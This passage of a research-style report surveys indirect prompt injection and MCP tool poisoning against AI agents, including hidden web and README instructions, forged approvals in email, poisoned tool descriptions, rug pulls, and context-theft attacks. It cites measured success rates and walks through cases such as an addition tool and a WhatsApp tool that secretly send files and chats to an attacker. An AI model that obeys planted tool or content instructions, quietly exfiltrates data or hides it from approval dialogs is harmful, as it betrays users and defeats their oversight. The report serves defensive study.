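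Xie and colleagues also tested four detectors, which flagged at most 14.8 per cent of the attacks when the text first arrived and at most 36.2 per cent when it reappeared. The definition of the attack covers people who type to the agent as users as well as those who plant text in content, so the 41.9 per cent may not match the rate for planted content alone.

### Where attackers can hide text

People usually see a web page as a browser displays it, while an agent often receives the underlying text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists several ways to exploit this difference. An attacker can shrink text to a single pixel, make it almost transparent, or mark it as hidden with standard web design tools. HTML comments and page metadata can also carry text that a browser does not display. An agent that reads the page's source would receive all of this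 text, while one that works only from screenshots would miss much of it.

Most hidden text is harmless. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched two million GitHub READMEs for HTML comments, hidden page elements, invisible Unicode characters and white text in LaTeX, a typesetting system. It found hidden text in 102,355 of them (5.1 per cent). A language model then looked for anything that could steer an AI agent and flagged text in 1,864 repositories, fewer than one in a thousand of the READMEs searched. The flagged text includes text that promotes a project, discourages AI use or gives agents ordinary operating instructions, so not all of it is an attack.

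### Visible instructions in README files

An attacker may not need to hide the instructions if they look like they belong in the file. Kao and colleagues tested this with ReadSecBench, a set of 500 real READMEs from GitHub, split evenly across five programming languages. They added instructions to each file that were worded like normal setup steps but would send private data to an outside server. The agent ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could use a terminal, the file system and the network. An attack counted as successful only if the agent actually sent the private data out.

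The attack's success rate reached 85 per cent and changed little with the programming language or the instruction's position in the file. Direct wording worked best. Instructions phrased as suggestions led to more refusals, partly because the agent skipped steps that appeared optional. Placing the instruction in a linked document made the attack slightly more effective, but the success rate fell when the agent had to follow more than two links.

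How the agent was told to send the file mattered more. In a smaller test with seven runs per condition, the agent uploaded the file in six runs when the instruction was in the README itself, and in all seven when it was one link away. When the instruction was to email the file to someone, the agent complied in one or two runs out of seven. Kao and colleagues think the model had learned to be cautious about email but not about uploads. Seven runs are too few to establish a precise rate, but the difference is large. It also suggests that an assistant's good behaviour with email is a poor guide to how it handles a file-sharing tool.

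The 85 per cent applies to a model released in early 2025. Kao and colleagues also tested four other models in a simulation, where 46 to 79 per cent of attacks made the model call a function that would have leaked data, so the weakness was not limited to one developer. These models are also from 2024 and 2025.

None of the 15 people who reviewed the altered READMEs identified the planted instruction in their 45 reviews. About half of the reviews mentioned nothing unusual, 40 per cent mentioned only grammar or awkward wording, and the rest expressed vague unease. However, Kao and colleagues had asked for comments on clarity and completeness, not security, and most of the reviewers were graduate students. The result shows that casual reading is a poor safeguard, but someone reviewing for security might notice the instruction.

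Used as automated reviewers, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 each flagged 90 per cent of the READMEs with a planted instruction and none of the harmless ones. That is a better result than Kao and colleagues suggest in their summary, where they conclude that no detector was reliable without too many false alarms. Both models missed most instructions placed in linked documents, where GPT-4o flagged 30 per cent and o3 10 per cent. Checking each linked document as the agent opens it might close much of that gap, though Kao and colleagues did not test this.

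### Attempts found on the open web

Laboratory tests show what an attack could do, but they don't measure how many people are attempting one. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) looked for attempts in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers searched for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage fit its page, and checked the results by hand. The phrase search alone would have been misleading, because most matches came from articles and papers about prompt injection.

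Many of the real attempts were pranks, such as hidden text telling an assistant to change its tone. Other website owners wanted to promote their business, influence how assistants summarised their pages or keep AI agents away. A few attempts were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete the user's files. Google found little sign of advanced attacks and judged that most of the people behind these attempts were experimenting or joking.

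Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could amount to only a few pages. The scan looked for known phrases, so it would probably have missed a false claim of approval, which contains none of them. It also excluded most social media and could not cover private email, which is how an attacker would reach the office assistant.

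The security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. But according to Help Net Security, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. A report by the security company Snyk, cited in *Bad Memory*, provides evidence of such a campaign outside ordinary web pages. It describes malicious add-ons for AI agents, distributed through a site called ClawHub, that altered the agents' memory files so that the attack would persist.

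### AgentDojo and repeated attempts

AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test both Progent and the minimiser by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, measures how well agents resist hidden instructions under controlled conditions. An attack succeeds if the agent makes the tool call the attacker wanted. A separate score measures whether the agent completes the user's task, because an agent that refused all work would resist every attack.

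The undefended agents in those two studies obeyed roughly half the time. The rates were much lower in a large public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), where three common strategies each succeeded 3.4 per cent of the time. One openly tried to override the agent's rules, one hid the instruction in legitimate-looking content, and one impersonated the user or someone in authority. The contest used different tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, so the two sets of figures do not measure a trend.

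A low rate per attempt offers limited comfort if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If each attempt had a 3.4 per cent chance of success and attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 97 per cent chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent. A model that recognises one version of an attack may recognise the next, but an attacker who learns from failures may improve. Either way, a developer's resistance figure is of little use without the number of attempts allowed. The active safeguards also matter, because a detector or a confirmation step in the finished product can stop an attack that would have succeeded against the model alone.

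### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, so a defence can do well by recognising those particular texts. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences against attackers who could change their approach. Their automated attacks worked in a loop: write several versions, score how close each one comes to succeeding, and use the best ones to write more. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Six of the defences against prompt injection show the range of results:

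| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text so the model pays more attention to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside content | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Scans the content with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans the content with a separate detector | 71% |
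| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks had been as low as 1 per cent against the first two defences and 2 per cent against SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these results, because the tests differed. People still did better than the automated search, which succeeded in 69 per cent of a selected set of tasks. The human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

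Unlike the supplier, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, could see how confident the detector was. The supplier cannot see how the office assistant reacts to a draft email, but could practise on another assistant first. An experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggests that this would help.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to an assistant that ran the same model. The user had not authorised the assistant to send any email, and an attack succeeded if the assistant sent one. For each of 150 scenarios, the attacker could make three series of up to 15 attempts, with feedback after each failure. This adaptive attack succeeded in 96.7 per cent of scenarios, whereas fixed emails had succeeded in only one (0.67 per cent).

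The attacker's first email already succeeded in 61.4 per cent of cases, so most of that increase did not depend on repeated feedback. The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt and had guidance on which kinds of claim an assistant tends to trust. It most often forged an earlier message in which the user gave permission, and included it in the email as part of a quoted conversation. Claude then treated the forged message as the user's own words.

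The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding in 63.3 per cent of cases against GPT-5.4, 89.3 per cent against GPT-5.2 and 92.6 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker could therefore develop an email on one model and send it to someone who uses another. The experiment measured unauthorised sending, not theft of private data, and the assistant's system prompt told it to act without asking the user. If the assistant had to ask before sending each email, the user would have a chance to stop the attack.

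Fixed tests still help estimate the risk from people who copy known attacks, which make up most of what Google found on the web. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. An attacker who wants one company's contract has more reason to adapt, so doing well on a fixed test is weak evidence that an agent would resist that attacker.

### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

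Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better models will not remove the problem entirely. Their formal argument rests on four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the situation, such as who requested it, whose data it involves and who authorised it. This extends contextual integrity from sharing information to taking actions.
2. The agent can verify some of these facts but not all of them.
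3. For some action, an attacker can create a situation that looks exactly like a legitimate one, including everything the agent has verified, although the action is inappropriate.
4. The agent's decision can depend only on what it observes, including its memory and the results of any checks.

It follows that the agent must act with the same probability, *p*, in both situations:

```
P(act in the attack) + P(refuse in the legitimate case) = p + (1 − p) = 1
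```

Suppose the supplier's email claims that a manager approved sending the contract thread, and the assistant cannot check. If the assistant sends the thread 30 per cent of the time, it leaks it in 30 per cent of attacks and wrongly refuses in 70 per cent of the cases where the manager did approve. However often it sends the thread, at least one of these error rates must be 50 per cent or higher.

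The mathematics is sound but simple, and the conclusion depends mostly on the third premise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem does not prove that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. They argue informally that these pairs will become more common as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can invent endless situations and each verification method covers only some of them.

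More verification can settle the question. The office assistant could look for the manager's approval in a company system that the supplier cannot edit, or it could ask the user. A forged message from the user is even easier to check, since a real one should normally be in the user's sent mail. The assistant in the experiment had only a tool for sending email, so it could not check. Many of its failures may therefore have been avoidable, but not with the tools it had.

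The two errors may also have very different costs. Let *q* be the share of such emails that are attacks, *L* the cost of a leak and *B* the cost of a wrongful refusal. The average cost per email is:

```
q × p × L + (1 − q) × (1 − p) × B
```

If one email in 1,000 is an attack and a leak is 5,000 times as bad as refusing a legitimate request, which has a loss of *B*, the average loss per email is 5*B* for always sending and about *B* for always refusing. Refusing is therefore the better policy, even though it is wrong in every legitimate case. This may be a minor inconvenience if the user only has to confirm the request, but it is a bigger problem for an agent that is supposed to work unattended for days.

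### What falling attack rates show

Newer models do better in some of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own tests. In one, which involved no attacker, a colleague's email asked for both an internal job that the user had authorised, such as creating a ticket, and a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. The table shows how often each model sent the unapproved message in 100 scenarios, and the results for the forged emails.

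| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails first developed against Claude | 89.3% | 63.3% | n/a |
| Unapproved message, no limit stated | 65% | 34% | 6% |
| Unapproved message, user required approval | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Attacks that relied on persuasion, such as warnings that a delay would harm the user, also rarely worked on Claude. They succeeded in 79.0 per cent of cases against GPT-5.2, although some of the successful emails broke the rules of the test by claiming that the user had agreed.

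These improvements do not contradict the theorem, because the models had evidence that could separate right from wrong actions. They do weaken the broader suggestion that agents will keep failing at high rates, since some failures that look like limits on what an agent can know are actually poor judgement. Agents also did better when they had seen examples of past requests that showed what a colleague was allowed to ask for. Claude's rate of carrying out requests beyond that authority fell from 29.9 to 7.0 per cent, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 36.2 to 24.5 per cent. An attacker who can influence those early examples could exploit this.

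A stronger test of the argument would use adaptive attackers and measure both how often their attacks succeed and how often the agent refuses legitimate requests that it cannot verify. If both rates were low, the ambiguous cases would have to be rare in practice. A low attack success rate alone could just mean that the agent refuses more requests.

Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. For the office assistant, the most useful result may be the one in the last row of the table. Once the user said that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude stopped sending unapproved ones. The test did not include an attacker who forged the approval.

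## Tool poisoning: instructions hidden in MCP tool descriptions

The supplier's planted email reaches the model only if a search returns it. The booking firm can reach the model more easily, because the host loads its tool description for every task. Tool poisoning exploits this by hiding instructions in a tool's name, its description or the notes on its parameters.

### Why a description can influence an agent more than a web page

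Web pages and emails reach the model as tool results, but a tool description often has a more privileged place in the context. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that hosts typically put descriptions in the system prompt, which developers train models to give extra weight.

The model also needs to follow a tool's description to use the tool properly. The Model Context Protocol specification encourages developers to put operating rules there. For a shopping-basket tool, it suggests stating that baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity, so that the model has this information before it creates one. An attacker's claim that the tool needs extra information can look like another of these rules.

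Users may never see that line. According to Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), the model reads the full description, while many host applications show the user only a simplified version.

These advantages help an attacker who writes specifically for tool descriptions, but they don't make every injection stronger. Li and colleagues cite earlier tests in which ordinary injection texts worked much less often in tool descriptions than in tool results. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two existing attacks each succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time when placed in a tool description. The paper's own attack text, written to resemble a workplace rule, succeeded 62.6 per cent of the time on the same tasks.

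### The addition tool

Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack in April 2025 on Cursor, a coding agent that supports MCP. Its malicious server offered a tool that adds two numbers. The attack went as follows:

1. The user connects the server. The tool takes the two numbers and a third argument, a free-text side note that addition doesn't need.
2. Cursor loads the description. Below an ordinary summary, it contains instructions to read two private files and copy them into the side note. One file lists the user's MCP servers and often holds passwords or keys for them. The other is a private key for logging in to remote computers.
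3. The user asks for a sum.
4. The model reads both files, using the file access that Cursor already has, and writes their contents into the side note.
5. Cursor asks the user to approve the call. Its dialog shows the tool's name but not the full arguments, even in the expanded view, so the key stays out of sight.
6. The user approves. The server receives the files and returns the correct sum.

The description also included instructions to explain the arithmetic and not to mention the files. The user got the right answer with a plausible explanation, and had a chance to refuse but no information that gave them a reason to. Invariant Labs showed that the attack could work but did not report how often it did.

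A malicious MCP server may need the model to reach data it can't get directly. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, notes that MCP servers are usually programs on the user's own computer, and such a program may be able to read the files itself. A remote server can't, so it needs the model to fetch them. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that even a local program normally gets the conversation only if the agent passes it as an argument.

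A local server also needs code to forward the data it receives. Willison added a line that does this to his simplified version of the addition tool. With a remote server, the data has already left the user's computer by the time the call arrives.

### The WhatsApp case

A malicious server can also cause a leak without the agent ever calling it. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to the addition tool and to a trusted email server. The addition tool's description now included a claim that all emails had to go to a particular address to avoid a technical problem. Cursor sent the user's emails to that address even when the user had specified a different recipient. It did not mention the change, which appeared only in the arguments of the email tool call. Invariant Labs calls it shadowing when one server's tool description changes how the agent uses another server's tool.

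Willison describes a more elaborate version, also by Invariant Labs, that stole WhatsApp messages. The user had connected two servers. One, whatsapp-mcp, lets an agent search contacts, list messages and send new ones from the user's account. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a "fact of the day".

The fact tool was harmless at first. The attacker later replaced its description with instructions for using WhatsApp's send tool. In them, the attacker claimed that messages had to go through a proxy number and that the agent had to include the user's recent chats so the proxy could confirm the user's identity. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent used the genuine WhatsApp tool to send the chats to the proxy number, which belonged to the attacker.

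The WhatsApp server worked correctly, and the agent sent the stolen chats as an ordinary WhatsApp message. The attacker's server only supplied text, so a record of tool calls would show a call to the trusted WhatsApp tool and none to the malicious one.

The agent put a long run of spaces before the stolen text, and Cursor hid horizontal scrollbars by default, so the approval dialog appeared to contain only a short greeting. The user might still have noticed the unfamiliar number in the dialog. Unless the attacker forwarded the message, the user might also have found out that the intended recipient never received it.

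Willison argues that this weakness is not specific to MCP, since a stranger's WhatsApp message could contain similar instructions.

### Variants

Attackers can change different parts of a tool's metadata, and the changes take effect at different times.

| Variant | What the attacker writes or changes | When it affects the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | The main description | When the host loads the tool list |
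| Poisoned parameter note | The explanation of one field | When the model fills in that field |
| Rug pull | The description of a tool the user has already approved | When the host reloads the list |
| Copied name | A name that matches another server's tool | When the model or host selects a tool |
| Implicit poisoning | A description that redirects the agent to a legitimate tool | When the model plans, without calling the poisoned tool |

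**Parameter notes** can be hard to tell from honest documentation. The booking firm could leave its main description clean and add a note that the title field must give the meeting's purpose and name everyone involved. A real booking system might want that information, so a reviewer could not easily call the note an attack.

Hu and colleagues compared four other places for a short instruction: the tool's name, a parameter's name, a parameter's default value and the main description. The description worked best, and the other three leave little room for natural-sounding text.

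**Copied names** are possible because MCP's specification recommends unique tool names only within each server, so two servers may both offer a tool named `search`. If a host confuses the two, a search meant for the company's files could go to an attacker, who would receive the search words without hiding any instruction. The specification advises hosts to tell such tools apart, for example by adding a server identifier to each name. It also warns hosts not to rely on the name a server gives itself, since another server could use the same one.

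In a **rug pull**, an attacker changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Willison reported in April 2025 that some hosts showed users the original description but did not tell them when it changed. Invariant Labs compares rug pulls to software packages that become malicious in a later version. A remote server makes the attack easier because its operator can change the description without installing anything on the user's computer.

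In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described how a rug pull could work in a finance department. An agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, helps analysts with suppliers' invoices. It can read the company's list of approved suppliers, use email and call an outside server that checks bank details. The service's manager approves that server without a separate security review.

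A developer later changes the description of the bank-details tool. The new description tells the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices and include a summary with its next request, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the summary with its request. The server passes the summary to the attacker and returns a believable answer. Each action looks legitimate on its own because the analyst has permission to see the invoices and the company has approved the server.

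Microsoft sensibly advises companies to review a changed tool description as carefully as a changed system prompt, since either can redirect the agent. Its evidence that such attacks are happening is limited. It writes that these techniques were "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents", but it gives no numbers, names no affected organisation and does not separate attacks by criminals from tests by researchers.

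Li and colleagues use the term **implicit poisoning** for attacks in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool, but the tool's description leads it to do harm with a legitimate one. In their example, a user asks the agent to read a file, and a poisoned description leads it to call a genuine file-writing tool instead and alter the user's private login key. Shadowing usually changes the arguments of a call the user wanted, whereas implicit poisoning makes the agent choose a different tool. A monitor that checks only calls to unfamiliar servers would miss both attacks.

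Li and colleagues tested the attack on nine models, using cases based on 45 real MCP servers. Three of the models ran both with and without reasoning. Success ranged from 7.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 84.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Reasoning made all three Qwen models more vulnerable:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.8% | 69.9% |
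| Qwen3-235B | 16.5% | 45.3% |

This may be because a model that works through a task's requirements is more likely to take a false one into account. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and all nine date from 2025 or earlier.

### Servers whose code steals the data

A malicious server may not need to influence the model. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, a program that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. Koi described it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. According to The Hacker News (2025), the package copied an official Postmark library of the same name.

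Koi found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of each email to an outside address. The developer later deleted the package.

Secondary accounts differ on how the theft worked. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* describes the new line as an instruction to agents to add the blind copy, which would make this a case of tool poisoning. SC Media reports that the malicious version added the copy automatically, which fits Koi's account of a single line of code. The confusion may have come from some of Koi's commentary, which portrays the assistant as obeying a tool's instruction to copy every email to a stranger.

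The case is therefore an example of malicious code. The model could write an ordinary request to send an email, and the server would then add the extra recipient. The timing still resembles a rug pull, since the harmful change came after a series of clean versions. That series may have been short, because ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives 15 September as the upload date, two days before the malicious release.

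The number of stolen emails is unknown. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) cites an estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 a day from Idan Dardikman, Koi's chief technology officer. He assumed that about 20 per cent of the 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, by some 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the downloads were counted, and they do not show how many people ran the program.

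Malicious code and poisoned descriptions call for different checks. Reading postmark-mcp's tool descriptions would not have revealed the theft, and neither would a dialog showing the arguments the model wrote. But a scan of a tool's code can miss a poisoned description. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the malicious tools had harmless code, so the parts of a scanner that look for dangerous code could not detect them. An attacker can also combine the two methods, using the description to obtain the data and the code to send it on.

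### Export presented as part of the task

The poisoned descriptions in these cases add a false requirement to the user's request rather than telling the model to abandon it. In the addition tool, the private files were supposedly needed to get the sum. In the WhatsApp case, the chats were supposedly part of an identity check, and in Microsoft's scenario the invoices supposedly helped detect fraud.

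This approach exploits the model's planning. An agent has to work out which steps a task needs, and the tool's own documentation is often its only source for what the tool requires. If a genuine booking tool requires a headcount, an agent that leaves it out has made a mistake. An agent that complies with a false requirement is following the same habit of doing what the documentation says, and it may treat the export as a normal part of doing the job well.

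Hu and colleagues measured how much giving a reason for an instruction affects whether a model follows it. They put an instruction to use a logging tool in a tool description and tested it on GPT-4o with GitHub tasks. Without a reason, the most successful wording worked in 12.4 per cent of runs. When they added that the logging was necessary for compliance, the most successful wording worked in 29.8 per cent. They tried only three wordings of each version, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the stated reason clearly influenced the model.

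Malicious tool descriptions are hard to filter out because legitimate ones also contain instructions. Hu and colleagues tried a detector that looks for instructions. It flagged 91 per cent of the malicious descriptions, but also 136 of 159 harmless ones (85.5 per cent). A company using it as a filter would block most of its legitimate tools.

### Theft of the conversation

Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested attacks that steal an agent's context. Such attacks can expose sensitive information even if the attacker never obtains a file.

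ContextLeak, an attack published in August, is designed to make an agent choose a malicious tool and pass it the user's request, the conversation history or the list of installed tools. The tool's name and description suggest that it needs this information to work correctly or reliably. Jia and colleagues developed the attack using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tried it on six others: GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-9B.

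| Data the attacker wanted | Qwen3-8B chose the malicious tool | Range for the six other models |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 92% | 60–82% |
| Conversation history | 89% | 65–77% |
| List of installed tools | 86% | 56–85% |

When a model chose the poisoned tool, it usually leaked a substantial amount of data. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the requests that Qwen3-8B leaked scored 0.99 and the conversation histories scored 0.85. The lists of tools it leaked were less complete, containing 65 per cent of the names on average.

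Jia and colleagues also tested Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the malicious tool, which posed as a memory tool, in 22 of 100 cases. The lower rate may reflect a more cautious model, but Claude also had 20 tools to choose from, while the attack had been developed with only a few competing tools. When Claude did choose the malicious tool, the text it passed scored 0.77. Jia and colleagues suggest that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable because they follow tool instructions better, but the Claude result shows that this is not a reliable rule.

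Log-To-Leak, published in October, instead aims to have the agent complete the user's task and then make one extra call to the attacker's logging tool. The call is meant to contain the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, that server's response and the agent's answer. The attacker disguises the call as routine logging, for example to meet an audit requirement.

Hu and colleagues tested four models on 555 requests across five MCP servers: GitHub, Mapbox, PayPal, Yahoo Finance and the browser tool Playwright. They counted an attack as successful only if the extra call came directly after the last legitimate one. The ranges below show how results varied across servers.

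| Model | Runs with the extra call | Accuracy of the logged fields |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.6–86.0% | 81.6–94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9–95.2% | 80.2–94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2–100% | 76.6–86.0% |
| GPT-5, three servers | 100% | 93.5–95.6% |

The table leaves out GPT-5's results on Yahoo Finance and Playwright. It made no extra calls there, but this is not evidence of resistance, because the only reason was that it wrote tool calls in an invalid format and could not complete the users' tasks either.

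The attack also worked with a simpler instruction to log the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 still made the extra call in at least 98.9 per cent of runs on every server. Hu and colleagues' more structured wording mainly helped against GPT-4o.

A completed task was poor evidence that no data had leaked. In 16 of the 18 valid combinations of model and server, the attack changed the share of completed tasks by less than 7 percentage points. Both exceptions involved GPT-5, whose completion rate fell from 72.1 to 50.6 per cent on GitHub and from 51.0 to 32.6 per cent on Mapbox, so a regular user might have noticed that something was wrong.

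Hu and colleagues reproduced the extra call in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tried only one configuration of each, so their results show that the attack can work in a finished product but not how often it would. In both studies, the malicious server was already installed. The extra call also works only if the host allows it without a separate check.

Existing defences did little to stop the attacks in either study. On GitHub tasks, three defences reduced Log-To-Leak's success rate against GPT-4o from 62.6 per cent to between 55.4 and 60.5 per cent. Four detectors, including one designed for MCP, each missed at least 97 per cent of ContextLeak's malicious descriptions.

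Training the model to resist injections had mixed results against ContextLeak. StruQ and the original SecAlign reduced how often a small Llama model chose the malicious tool from between 34 and 67 per cent to 10 per cent or less. Meta SecAlign, a later version, made almost no difference. Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model becoming worse at using tools in general. Their figures only partly support this, because the quality of the arguments it passed to tools fell, but its rate of choosing the correct tool barely changed, from 18 per cent to 15 and 17 per cent. Since the model chose correctly less than one time in five even before the training, the test cannot show whether such training would protect a capable agent.

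### What the MCP specification requires

Invariant Labs wrote in 2025 that MCP's security model assumed tool descriptions were trustworthy. The current specification, from July 2026, is more cautious. Its strictest rule requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. That rule does not clearly cover tool descriptions, because annotations are optional properties that describe how a tool behaves and are separate from the description field.

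In a March blog post, the maintainers described the rule as a compromise in which annotations are only hints and each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A draft overview of the specification from July states more broadly that "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" should be considered untrusted. This could reasonably include the description field, but "should" makes it weaker than the rule on annotations.

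Both passages make an exception for trusted servers, which weakens them against a rug pull. In Microsoft's scenario, the company had approved the bank-details server before its description changed. Calling a description untrusted also doesn't specify how the host should handle it, since the model must read the description to use the tool.

The overview requires hosts to get the user's explicit consent before invoking a tool. But by then, a poisoned description may already have influenced the model's plan. In the WhatsApp case, the user would be approving a call to the genuine WhatsApp tool.

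The specification allows a server to change its tool list. A server that supports change notices should alert the clients that have asked for them, which then request the new list. The specification's diagram of this process includes no step in which the user reviews or approves the new descriptions.

The list may also vary with the caller's credentials, for instance to show only the tools a user has permission to use. A security reviewer with a different account could therefore see different tools from those the office assistant loads.

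The NSA guidance says that safe default behaviour will have to come from careful implementation, clearer specifications and better validation tools. For now, the host application determines whether the user learns that the booking firm has rewritten its tool description.

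## How often tool poisoning succeeds, and what checking tool descriptions achieves

Hosts mostly pass a server's tool descriptions straight to the model, so whether a poisoned description works depends largely on whether the model obeys it. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large attempt to measure how often this happens. Each test placed a poisoned tool beside legitimate ones, drawn from 353 tools on 45 public MCP servers, and recorded the call that the model wrote in response to a harmless request. An attack counted as successful if the model used a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. The average success rate was 36.5 per cent across 20 settings (16 models, four of which ran both with and without reasoning). OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8 per cent.

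Attacks that changed an argument in a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time. Attacks that led the model to call a different tool succeeded 26.7 or 36.7 per cent of the time, depending on the type. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that refused most often, did so in fewer than 3 per cent of cases.

Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the planted text. But in 18.9 per cent of the failures that Wang and colleagues analysed, the model called the poisoned tool directly. They counted this as a failure because the attack was no longer stealthy, but a real malicious server would have received whatever the model wrote in the arguments.

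### A test in which the tools ran

All the models in MCPTox date from 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark scores only the calls they wrote. Shaikh and Montaruli, who audited the code of twelve frameworks, also attacked agents built with them and let the tools run. They carried out the tests in July 2026 for a workshop in November. Each run went as follows:

1. The agent connects to an honest MCP server, which has five tools for handling files and making web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned tools.
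2. The agent can read a folder that contains a planted secret.
3. A user makes a harmless request, and the agent works on it until it finishes.
4. A separate logging server, which stands in for the attacker's, records any request that reaches it.

The researchers combined 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios for a total of 9,720 runs. One of the 12 frameworks was actually OpenAI's plain programming interface, included as a comparison without a framework. After they removed errors and unsupported combinations, 9,215 runs remained, and the attack succeeded in 22.9 per cent of them. A second complete round gave an overall success rate within 0.1 percentage points of the first and the same verdict in 93.5 per cent of individual runs.

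The 22.9 per cent average depends on which attacks the researchers chose, because success rates varied greatly between them. Instructions hidden in invisible characters never worked. A class the paper calls parameter binding worked in 51.9 per cent of runs, and descriptions that used Chinese or German text to present the theft as a compliance duty worked in 66.0 per cent.

### What counted as a successful attack

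Shaikh and Montaruli sorted the 2,113 successful attacks by the strongest evidence they had for each one.

| Strongest evidence | Runs | Share of successful attacks | Share of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the logging server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached the logging server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made a call the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the logging server | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

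Verified theft of the secret therefore occurred in about 2.8 per cent of valid runs. This probably underestimates how often the attacks would have stolen something. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the last row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server and included the logging server's address in the arguments. The researchers had built those tools to record the call and return a dummy answer, so nothing could reach the logging server that way. In a real attack, the call would have delivered the arguments to the attacker through the malicious server.

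Those calls may not all have contained the secret, because the address alone was enough for the run to count. If all of them had, the theft rate would have been 14.3 per cent.

In another 290 runs in the last row, the agent read files but made no network request, so those runs were over-retrieval rather than exports. The headline rate of 22.9 per cent is best read as the share of runs in which the agent obeyed the attacker in some way.

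### Differences between frameworks

Tool poisoning succeeded at nearly the same rate in nine of the 12 set-ups, including the plain OpenAI interface, where the rate was 25.3 per cent. The typical framework therefore gave no more protection than using none.

| Set-up | Attack success rate | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | It rarely completes the outgoing call that the attack needs |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | It rejects a tool whose name is already in use |
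| Nine others | 23.4–26.1% | No deliberate defence |
| smolagents | 34.4% | It presents tools to the model as Python code |

The two lower rates come from design choices that developers made for reasons other than stopping tool poisoning. Fourteen of the 45 scenarios reuse the name of a legitimate tool. Pydantic AI refuses to register the duplicate, so 250 of its runs ended before the model received any input, and the researchers counted them as resisted. Without those runs, its rate would be 25.0 per cent, similar to the nine others.

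Given duplicate names, five other frameworks, including LangChain and smolagents, would have failed or dropped one of the two definitions. Shaikh and Montaruli avoided this by merging the servers' tool lists themselves and keeping the malicious version. This allowed the attacks to run, but it may have removed some accidental protection that a developer using those frameworks would have had.

Set-ups with similar average success rates can also differ in how well they work against particular models. Across the nine similar set-ups, the success rate against Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points, compared with 10.2 points for the median model.

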